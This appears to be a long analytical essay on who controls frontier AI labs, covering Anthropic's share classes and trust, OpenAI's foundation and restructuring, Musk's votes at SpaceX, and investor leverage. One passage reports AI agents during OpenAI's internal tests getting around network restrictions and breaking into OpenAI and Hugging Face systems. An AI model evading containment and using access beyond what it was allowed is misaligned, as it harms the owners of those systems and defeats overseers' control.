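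So far, data on the wider economy provide little reassurance. KfW Research, part of Germany's state development bank, puts US productivity growth at 2.3% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, up from about 1.4% before generative AI. It can't tell whether AI or the business cycle caused the improvement, and cites research finding that companies' AI investments don't yet show up in productivity data. The economics newsletter The Overshoot likewise attributes the excitement more to expectations than to hard data.

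Sceptics can also point to the labs' own accounts. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion and had produced no free cash flow over its lifetime. Rolfes estimates that Amazon and Google, two of its largest shareholders, may account for 15% to 30% of its revenue. Part of that is probably resale to ordinary customers through their cloud services, but if either company pulled back, Anthropic would lose both an investor and a source of sales. Cheap open-weight models are another threat. Axios describes the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI as the "first major crack" in the promise of easy returns that venture firms had been making to their LPs.

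Against this, the number of paying customers is growing every month. According to Rolfes, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion in late 2024 to about $9 billion a year later and $47 billion by May 2026. More than a thousand companies were paying it over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier. Many dot-com companies in 1999 had high valuations and hardly any sales. Anthropic's May valuation was about 20 times its annualized revenue, which is expensive but within the range that investors pay for fast-growing software companies. It also expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter, before the cost of paying staff in shares.

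When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025, an Axios columnist warned of an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the frontier labs. Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic then grew enormously, and the columnist has since admitted to looking alarmist. Cheap competitors have now arrived at least twice without stopping the labs' growth, though the next warning could still be right.

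The evidence doesn't justify saying that AI investment as a whole is or isn't a bubble. Anthropic's valuation could be reasonable while the data-centre companies overbuild, or the data centres could pay off while competition between labs destroys the labs' margins. The weakest investments are probably the small companies that raised money at high valuations because investors couldn't invest in the few leading labs.

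Past booms suggest that many of the AI start-ups now being funded will fail and that some of the survivors will be exceptional. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared American start-ups that received their first venture money when investors were funding many companies with those that received it in quieter times. The start-ups from hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did had higher valuations on their first day of trading. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Carelessness among investors should not, by itself, have made the successes better than usual. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful money lets investors try stranger ideas, because a start-up whose first experiment works can count on raising more.

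The gains from those experiments do not necessarily go to the people who paid for them. Telecommunications investors in the late 1990s financed fibre-optic networks that carried much of the next decade's internet traffic, but many of those investors lost nearly everything.

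## What charters and prospectuses show about who controls frontier labs

Investors who bought into Anthropic in May 2026 have so far done much better than the telecommunications investors of the 1990s, but they got very little say in running the company. A shareholder's say depends mostly on the company's charter, which sets out the rights of each class of share. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also publish a prospectus, which describes those rights and the risks they pose to buyers. These documents are better evidence than press releases because a court can enforce a charter and buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus.

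Charters contain little about AI models, so readers have to infer who could block a training run or a release from who picks the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who can change the rules for both.

### Five classes of Anthropic share

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company divides its stock into five classes and offers only Class A to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
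|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and financial investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
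| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the other three directors. The seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. If the founders agree, they win every general vote, even if all other shareholders oppose them. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that only four of them need to agree. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has been at Anthropic since January 2021 but has no part in the founders' company.

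*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what happens if the founders disagree or leave. If most of them can't agree, their company has to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, so outsiders decide the matter. If the company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the special share disappears. Since two is a majority of three, two people could one day control the general vote.

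The founders' voting power depends little on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of these holdings. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the special share. If all seven did so, people who owned about 0.2% of Anthropic would cast 50.1% of the votes. Giving shares to charity need not reduce the founders' votes either. Rijo reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei the permanent right to vote their shares.

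By contrast, Amazon and Google have no votes from their stakes in Anthropic, which were 14.6% and 13.4% after the listing, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, also paid $26 billion for new Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

Around a third of Anthropic's stock is non-voting, so buyers in the public offering got roughly 4% of the general vote for their $81 billion. Those votes can matter only if the founders disagree among themselves.

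### The trust's four directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares. They are supposed to choose most of the company's directors without a financial interest in the result. Anthropic says it created the trust because the directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put the public interest ahead of profit, but the public can't vote them out if they don't.

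The trust can elect and remove four directors, though Zinner notes that one of these seats needs further approval. The trust has no vote on general matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that the company explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. So the trustees can't cancel a release themselves, but they could replace directors who refused to cancel it, and the new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This would take time, while a release can happen in an afternoon.

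Just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the LessWrong writer loops describes a narrower power in the charter of early October. Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning presumably gave the trustees a chance to stop these actions through their directors. loops doesn't mention training runs or ordinary releases among them.

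The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, so a majority can remove a colleague by declining to renew the term. Shareholders have no vote on trustees, but Anthropic says that trustees make their choice "in consultation with Anthropic", and they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the committee that hears about new trustees first. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to have only independent directors, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to provide independent oversight, but its power over the board also allows a founder to serve on this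 committee.

The four trustees at the time of the filing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke and Stubbs had joined since June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because the trustees might notice a reckless merger or a conflict of interest but would depend on others to tell them whether a safety test was any good.

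The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. For at least four months, then, the board had three directors from the trust and three others, although the trust held a majority of the seats, and loops reports that the charter at the time gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the casting vote.

An objection to a release could naturally start in a board committee on safety and risk, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust put both men on the board, but they would still need two more votes on a full board.

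### What venture investors gave up

Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The seat carried real power under earlier charters, when some decisions needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the directors, according to loops. A private agreement listed those decisions. By October the charter gave that director little power beyond some influence over dilution, though another private agreement with investors probably contained further powers.

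Investors have had no board seats of their own since the listing. The trust fills four seats, and the founders fill three through their control of the general vote. Razavi or another venture partner could still serve, but only if the trust or the founders chose them.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Investors probably gave up little by agreeing, because their single director could not outvote the other six, and a fund near the end of its life benefits much more from a public listing than from voting rights in 2030.

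### Could shareholders still abolish the trust?

Some critics suspected early on that the trust had no real power. AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI companies, argued that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that it could act against shareholders' wishes.

The suspicion had a good basis. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's own lawyers, described three ways to change the trust's rules. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the rules without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe for shareholders and said the required majority would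 grow over time, but they didn't give the percentage.

The failsafe survived at least into 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard law paper which noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such mechanism in the charter, which required the trust's own consent to convert its special shares into ordinary ones, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing.

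The new share classes change who could use such a power. Any supermajority of the general vote now has to include the founders, because the other shareholders have only 49.9% between them. Mutual funds, venture firms and pension funds therefore couldn't remove the trust without the founders, even with support from Amazon and Google, whose shares don't count in that vote.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This explains the purpose of Class E, the employees' stock with no claim on profits. According to Rijo, employees who join a rival lose these shares, so a competitor couldn't gain a block of votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

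AI Lab Watch was therefore right that the trust can be overruled. It warned that investors might remove a trust that put safety ahead of profit, but the listing has made this much harder. The people who can now overrule the trust run the company or work there.

If the trust's directors blocked a release that the founders thought was safe, the founders would have to persuade employees to side with them against the trust. That would be difficult, since many employees joined because of Anthropic's stated mission. But employees also own shares that a successful release would make more valuable, so it is hard to predict how they would vote.

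When the founders leave, their special share will disappear and ordinary shareholders will control the whole general vote. But the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors would probably have to win votes in several different years to replace all the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

### OpenAI's foundation

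OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. In October 2025, after investors had pressed for a more conventional structure, it turned this company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors, including several venture firms, the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted these stakes.

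The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Dilution therefore reduces its financial stake but not its control of the board. The Foundation has more power over its company's board than Anthropic's trust, which elects four of seven directors. Venture firms that invested billions in OpenAI cannot elect any directors.

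The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let the change go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's.

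On paper, the committee has the clearest power to refuse a release at any of the three labs. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it doesn't have to replace anyone first. But the Foundation's board was supposed to supervise the company, and when the new structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

The power to block a release can also come too late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. The agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released these agents, so blocking their release would not have prevented the break-ins. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic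 in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Even someone with the authority to stop the work in May would have needed to know there was a reason to.

The October 2025 conditions may also change. A legal scholar told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Investors couldn't vote for such a change, but they could push for it by refusing to pay the price OpenAI wanted. The two attorneys general would then decide whether to agree.

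OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential prospectus to the SEC, a first step towards a listing, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while". The SEC's staff can comment on a confidential prospectus before the public sees it, so investors cannot yet learn from it what votes they would get.

### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

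No trust or foundation oversees SpaceX, which has owned xAI since the two merged. Its June listing valued the company at $1.765 trillion and raised $75 billion, or $86 billion with the extra shares the banks could sell. Buyers got between 4% and 5% of the company.

Musk's control comes from shares with extra votes. Before the merger and the listing, filings with the US communications regulator put his stake at about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes. Both deals will have changed these numbers, but the other shareholders' votes would have to nearly quadruple to match his, and selling 5% of the company to the public adds far fewer votes than that. Musk also received more SpaceX shares in exchange for his large stake in xAI.

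Electing directors takes a majority of the votes. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law normally requires two thirds of the votes to change a charter. A holder with 79% of the votes can therefore choose the board and change the charter without anyone else's support.

Venture investors have had a larger presence on SpaceX's board than on the other two labs' boards. Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of Founders Fund, served on it for years. Both had backed Musk's companies early and knew him well, so they may have had real influence as advisers. But a director who tried to stop Musk from training a model would need Musk's votes to stay on the board.

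xAI once had a public purpose in its legal form. It started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, roughly the equivalent of Anthropic's form, but gave up that status the following year. SpaceX is an ordinary company.

Musk can thus refuse a training run or a release at xAI, and so can managers he authorizes to do so. If he wants to go ahead, nobody else can use shareholder votes to stop him, though governments, courts and suppliers could still get in the way.

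### Does founder control protect safety decisions?

The argument for founder control starts from the worry that shareholders can pressure a public company to release an unsafe model. Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous ability in a finished model and wants to spend six months fixing it. Competitors take some of its customers, the share price falls by a third, and a hedge fund buys shares and campaigns for new directors who will release the model. The campaign would fail because the founders elect three directors and the trust elects four.

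On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A decision that is good for safety may therefore be bad for the share price, and shareholders can't replace the directors who make it. Anthropic also warns that Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, an expensive delay for safety may surprise some shareholders.

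But the same votes would defeat shareholders who wanted more caution. If a group of pension funds decided that Anthropic was releasing models too quickly, they couldn't elect a single director without the founders' support. The structure gives the founders' judgement more power, whether it is good or bad, and can't make them careful. Anthropic calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true today, but the special share has no end date, and the founders' views could change over twenty years.

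Founders also have money at stake. Even after giving away 80% of their shares, each would keep about $4 billion at the listing price. They probably don't need more money, but their influence over AI also depends on the company remaining one of the leading labs. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it won't slow down alone. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders but not from competition, so founder control leaves the larger problem unsolved if the main pressure to release models comes from OpenAI and Google.

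A low share price can also hurt a company whose shareholders have no power over it. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and if these lose value, employees are more likely to leave. It may also need to sell more stock to pay for computing power, which would dilute existing owners more if the price is low. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance. That pressure seems more likely to come through pay and fundraising than through a shareholder vote.

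Data on other companies are of limited help here. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This counts against the idea that founder control usually hurts investors. But the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so these companies might have done well anyway. Share returns also don't measure whether a company took risks with other people's safety.

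Even shareholders without useful votes can sue under Delaware law if they hold at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation and think its directors have failed to balance profit against their other duties. At the listing price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no reasonable person could have approved it. The plaintiff could be an investor who thinks the company is too cautious or one who thinks it is reckless.

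Texas gives companies more protection from shareholder lawsuits. A 2025 law lets a listed Texas company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own to sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing valuation, a 3% minimum would have required a plaintiff to own $53 billion of stock. SpaceX investors may therefore have fewer votes and less access to the courts than Anthropic investors.

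The case for founder control is stronger when somebody else can remove the managers. Anthropic's trust can do so, as long as the trustees fill their seats and the employees don't side with the founders against them. OpenAI's Foundation can too, if enough of its directors are independent of the company. At SpaceX, the case depends on Musk alone. He could halt a dangerous training run faster than either of the other labs' boards because he wouldn't have to persuade a committee, but if he wants to continue, nobody inside the company has the votes to stop him.

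Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for such arrangements. A lab should name the person who can stop a system, give the date that power took effect, publish how often people have challenged or stopped a decision, and show that somebody has used the power or tested it in front of outside observers. They would accept a lab's admission that it has never stopped anything. The trust's known actions are mostly appointments, along with a closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A more informative step would be a drill in which Anthropic picks a model that is nearly ready, has the trust's directors order a halt, and records how many hours pass before work stops.

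## What financing terms, supply contracts and disputes show about investors' leverage

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which the charter allowed. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Investors had no vote on either decision, so any effect they had came through money, contracts or persuasion.

Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected the claims because Musk had filed them too late, without deciding whether they were true (Fortune, 2026). The emails, texts and testimony are still useful, but Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits, so they probably make Microsoft look more powerful than a complete set would. It is also harder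 to show that an investor changed what a lab did than to show that it held a right or made a threat, since rights can go unused and threats can change nothing.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman. The four relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site that covered the trial. Toner testified that the board had no input from Microsoft or any other investor, according to a live report by Lopatto (2026). Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion by then, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. McCauley's description of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", reported by Piedmont Exedra, was accurate that Friday.

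Venture investors quickly began pressing for Altman's return. Joshua Kushner's firm, Thrive Capital, had invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier that year at a valuation of $29 billion and was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at $86 billion. *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called Kushner first on the Friday and that the two spoke around the clock for five days. Lightcap recalled Kushner offering help rather than making demands, though he was speaking for a flattering magazine profile. By Monday some venture firms were considering suing the board, according to *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023).

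Thrive's unfinished purchase of employee shares probably mattered more than the phone calls or the talk of a lawsuit. Employees had expected to sell within weeks, at a valuation almost three times that of Thrive's earlier investment. That weekend, Reuters' *OpenAI’s US$86bil share sale in jeopardy after CEO’s firing* (2023) reported that the sale was in doubt. Thrive hardly needed to threaten anyone, because the deal had not closed and it could still withdraw. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on once Altman returned.

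Microsoft gave the employees an alternative to OpenAI. On Saturday its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, ready to register on Monday morning, and on Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. That sum, roughly $33 million for each of about 750 employees, would have matched their pay and the OpenAI shares they had yet to earn.

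The plan was believable because Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff and already had a licence, under its earlier contracts, to the technology they had built. Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft would have all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared, a remark the FTC later quoted. He testified that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing" but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking told BNN Bloomberg that the company was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the governance changed.

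On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss him, then changed sides. He testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". McCauley said the board had heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were calling employees, so the protest may not have been entirely spontaneous.

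The employees' influence is hard to separate from Microsoft's, because resigning is much easier if a rich company has promised you the same job. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote over the weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign, so the revolt seems to have started before Microsoft's public offer. The offer made the revolt larger, or at least more credible, and the employees' threat changed the board's decision. The venture firms added pressure, but nobody can say whether the result would have been different without them.

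Microsoft also had some say in who joined the new board. On Tuesday Altman texted its executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. They objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had long sat on Amazon's board, GeekWire reported after the court released the names. Neither became a director. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined later. But Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board.

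Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's answers. The board in effect ignored Microsoft's answer about Summers. It is unknown whether it would have chosen Greene or Gordon if Nadella hadn't objected to them. His objections were commercial, since both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's own suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

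### A veto, a revenue target and two refusals

Microsoft's strongest formal right dates from its first investment, of $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's new for-profit arm needed approval for certain "Major Decisions" from limited partners who had contributed most of its money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto these decisions, which included mergers, payouts to partners, closing the company and changing its structure. GeekWire's examples do not include dismissing the chief executive, which fits with the board's silence in 2023. But the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic during the crisis, according to Lopatto. If the 2019 terms still applied, Microsoft could have blocked that merger.

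It is harder to find a case where an investor got OpenAI to do something, and the best candidate is a revenue target from 2022. Mira Murati, then in charge of OpenAI's partnerships, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. According to her notes, people inside the company cited that goal more than any other that year. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's Nadella and Scott needed to see it met before they could justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies.

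Here an investor's funding seems to have changed what a lab did, without a vote or a board seat. The evidence is indirect, since Murati was repeating what Altman said Microsoft had said, and a chief executive may find it convenient to blame an investor for an unpopular target. Altman was already keen on revenue, and had written to Microsoft in 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft's condition probably sped up a change he already favoured.

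ChatGPT's first months are weaker evidence of investor leverage. In January 2023 Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella said sooner was best. The paid version came out on 1 February, about when Altman had planned, so Nadella's answer had no visible effect. But Microsoft, the largest investor, was getting advance notice and a chance to comment without holding a board seat, while board members Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's original release from Twitter.

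Some funders have refused to give OpenAI money, but this did not change its plans. In 2017, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft decided the deal would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google instead. A company gains little influence by refusing to supply a lab if a competitor will take the order.

When OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Musk insisted on control and most of the economic interest. The other founders refused, and he left the board early in 2018. OpenAI still needed money for computers. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever said in court, as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Within about a year and a half of Musk's exit, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. It needed the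 money enough to grant Microsoft a veto, a narrower right than the control Musk had demanded.

By 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft could not build giant supercomputers for both itself and OpenAI, so investing in OpenAI left less for its own AI teams. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could threaten not to invest again, but carrying out the threat would have damaged its own plans.

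### Money that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's investors tied later funding rounds to the restructuring it completed in October 2025. Press reports on the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 said that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. Such a condition gives investors more leverage as time passes, because a lab that has spent the money on computing can't return it. The lab must then either restructure or raise billions more from investors who know it missed the deadline.

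SoftBank set a shorter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Under the terms SoftBank announced, half the money did not depend on the restructuring, although GeekWire describes SoftBank's investment as entirely dependent on it.

The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent, because a change of structure was a Major Decision. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered this change. SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's position, because OpenAI could lose $20 billion if Microsoft delayed past December. Microsoft's leverage was limited, though, since it would also have suffered if OpenAI had run short of money.

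Microsoft and OpenAI bargained over how to turn Microsoft's limited claim on profits into shares. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because its limited claim would then make up a larger share of the company. For example, a claim worth $60 billion is 40% of a $150 billion company but only 17% of a $353 billion one. Microsoft received 32.5%, which SoftBank's investment diluted to 27%.

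Microsoft also removed the cap on its returns and obtained a promise from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In exchange, it gave up its right to the first offer whenever OpenAI needed new computing capacity. Most important for control of the technology, OpenAI's board can no longer cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. An independent panel now has to make any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

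So Microsoft's right to refuse helped it remove a power that the nonprofit's board had held over it. The investors' effect on the restructuring as a whole is less clear, because OpenAI's managers wanted it too. The investors mainly made it expensive to abandon. They also didn't get everything in the original plan, announced in December 2024, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence than the investors over whether the nonprofit kept control. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and SoftBank went ahead with the $40 billion financing anyway.

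Microsoft has since lost some of its leverage over OpenAI. Six days after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. By May 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their agreement again. Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud company. A supplier is less able to ask for a veto in return for computing power when it is no longer its customer's only source.

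### Asking investors not to back rivals

A popular lab can also put conditions on its investors. When OpenAI raised the $6.6 billion, it asked the investors not to back five other companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had started after leaving OpenAI, were developing large models. Perplexity and Glean make AI search products.

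*Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) quotes an earlier message from the trial exhibits in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that few companies ever could. He was discussing a director who had co-founded a rival lab, Inflection.

Accounts differ on how firm the 2024 request was. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, describes exclusivity as part of the funding arrangement, while The Decoder (2024) says the request was not legally binding. According to Foretek's *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (2025), Altman told the court that he had never barred investors in xAI from investing in OpenAI. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned summary of the court file, adds that he admitted to a narrower rule, under which investors who received OpenAI's confidential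 information would lose access to it if they made a non-passive investment in a competitor.

If that summary is right, an investor could back a rival but lost access to information by doing so. This is much milder than a ban, and there is a decent case for it, since a firm that advises Anthropic probably shouldn't be reading OpenAI's plans. Musk's side asked for an injunction against the alleged ban. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request and observed that xAI had pointed to news articles as evidence, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

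Several of the biggest investors did not follow the request for long. Altimeter, Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took part in OpenAI's 2024 round, then invested in Anthropic in May 2026, with Altimeter as one of the lead investors. Microsoft and Nvidia, also in the OpenAI round, bought Anthropic shares when the company listed. Anthropic did not name Thrive, Khosla Ventures or Tiger Global among the investors it announced in May. They may have kept a promise, or thought they already had enough money in AI labs.

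Clark noted in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that venture firms used to routinely avoid investing in direct competitors. That custom was already fading when OpenAI tried to enforce it. Mascarenhas reported in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* that Sequoia, an OpenAI investor, had joined xAI's $6 billion round earlier in 2024. OpenAI may have delayed some investments in its rivals, but they went on to raise enormous sums.

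### When the supplier is also a lender and a shareholder

Microsoft noticed early that an investor can earn more by selling to a lab than by owning part of it. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from OpenAI's cloud bills. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports from the trial that Microsoft had taken in nearly $9.5 billion of OpenAI-linked revenue by March 2025, after investing more than $13 billion.

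A chip company can be a lab's supplier, shareholder and lender at the same time. Suppose it leases equipment to the lab for $1 billion a year and buys $1 billion of the lab's shares. The lab uses the share money to pay the first year's rent. The chip company now has its cash back, reports $1 billion in sales and owns the shares. The next year, the lab is short of cash, so the chip company accepts a promissory note instead of the rent. At 9% interest compounded annually, the lab will owe about $1.54 billion on that note after five years.

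If the lab does well, the chip company is repaid and its shares in the lab gain value. If the lab fails, the shares may be worthless, but lenders are paid before shareholders, and the chip company may be able to lease the equipment to somebody else. One of the cloud companies the FTC studied similarly wrote that if its AI partner could not pay, it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it internally.

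Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, has offered the notes that can cover the rent, and bought about $1 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. According to Zinner, some of the share purchases in that sale replaced money that suppliers had already promised.

| Buyer | Other business with Anthropic | Shares bought at the listing | Earlier promise still open |
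|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing and chips | About $10 billion | $10 billion, down from $20 billion |
| AMD | Chips | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment and loans | About $1 billion | None reported |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners | Chips, cloud computing or memory, directly or through others | About $12.5 billion in total | None reported |

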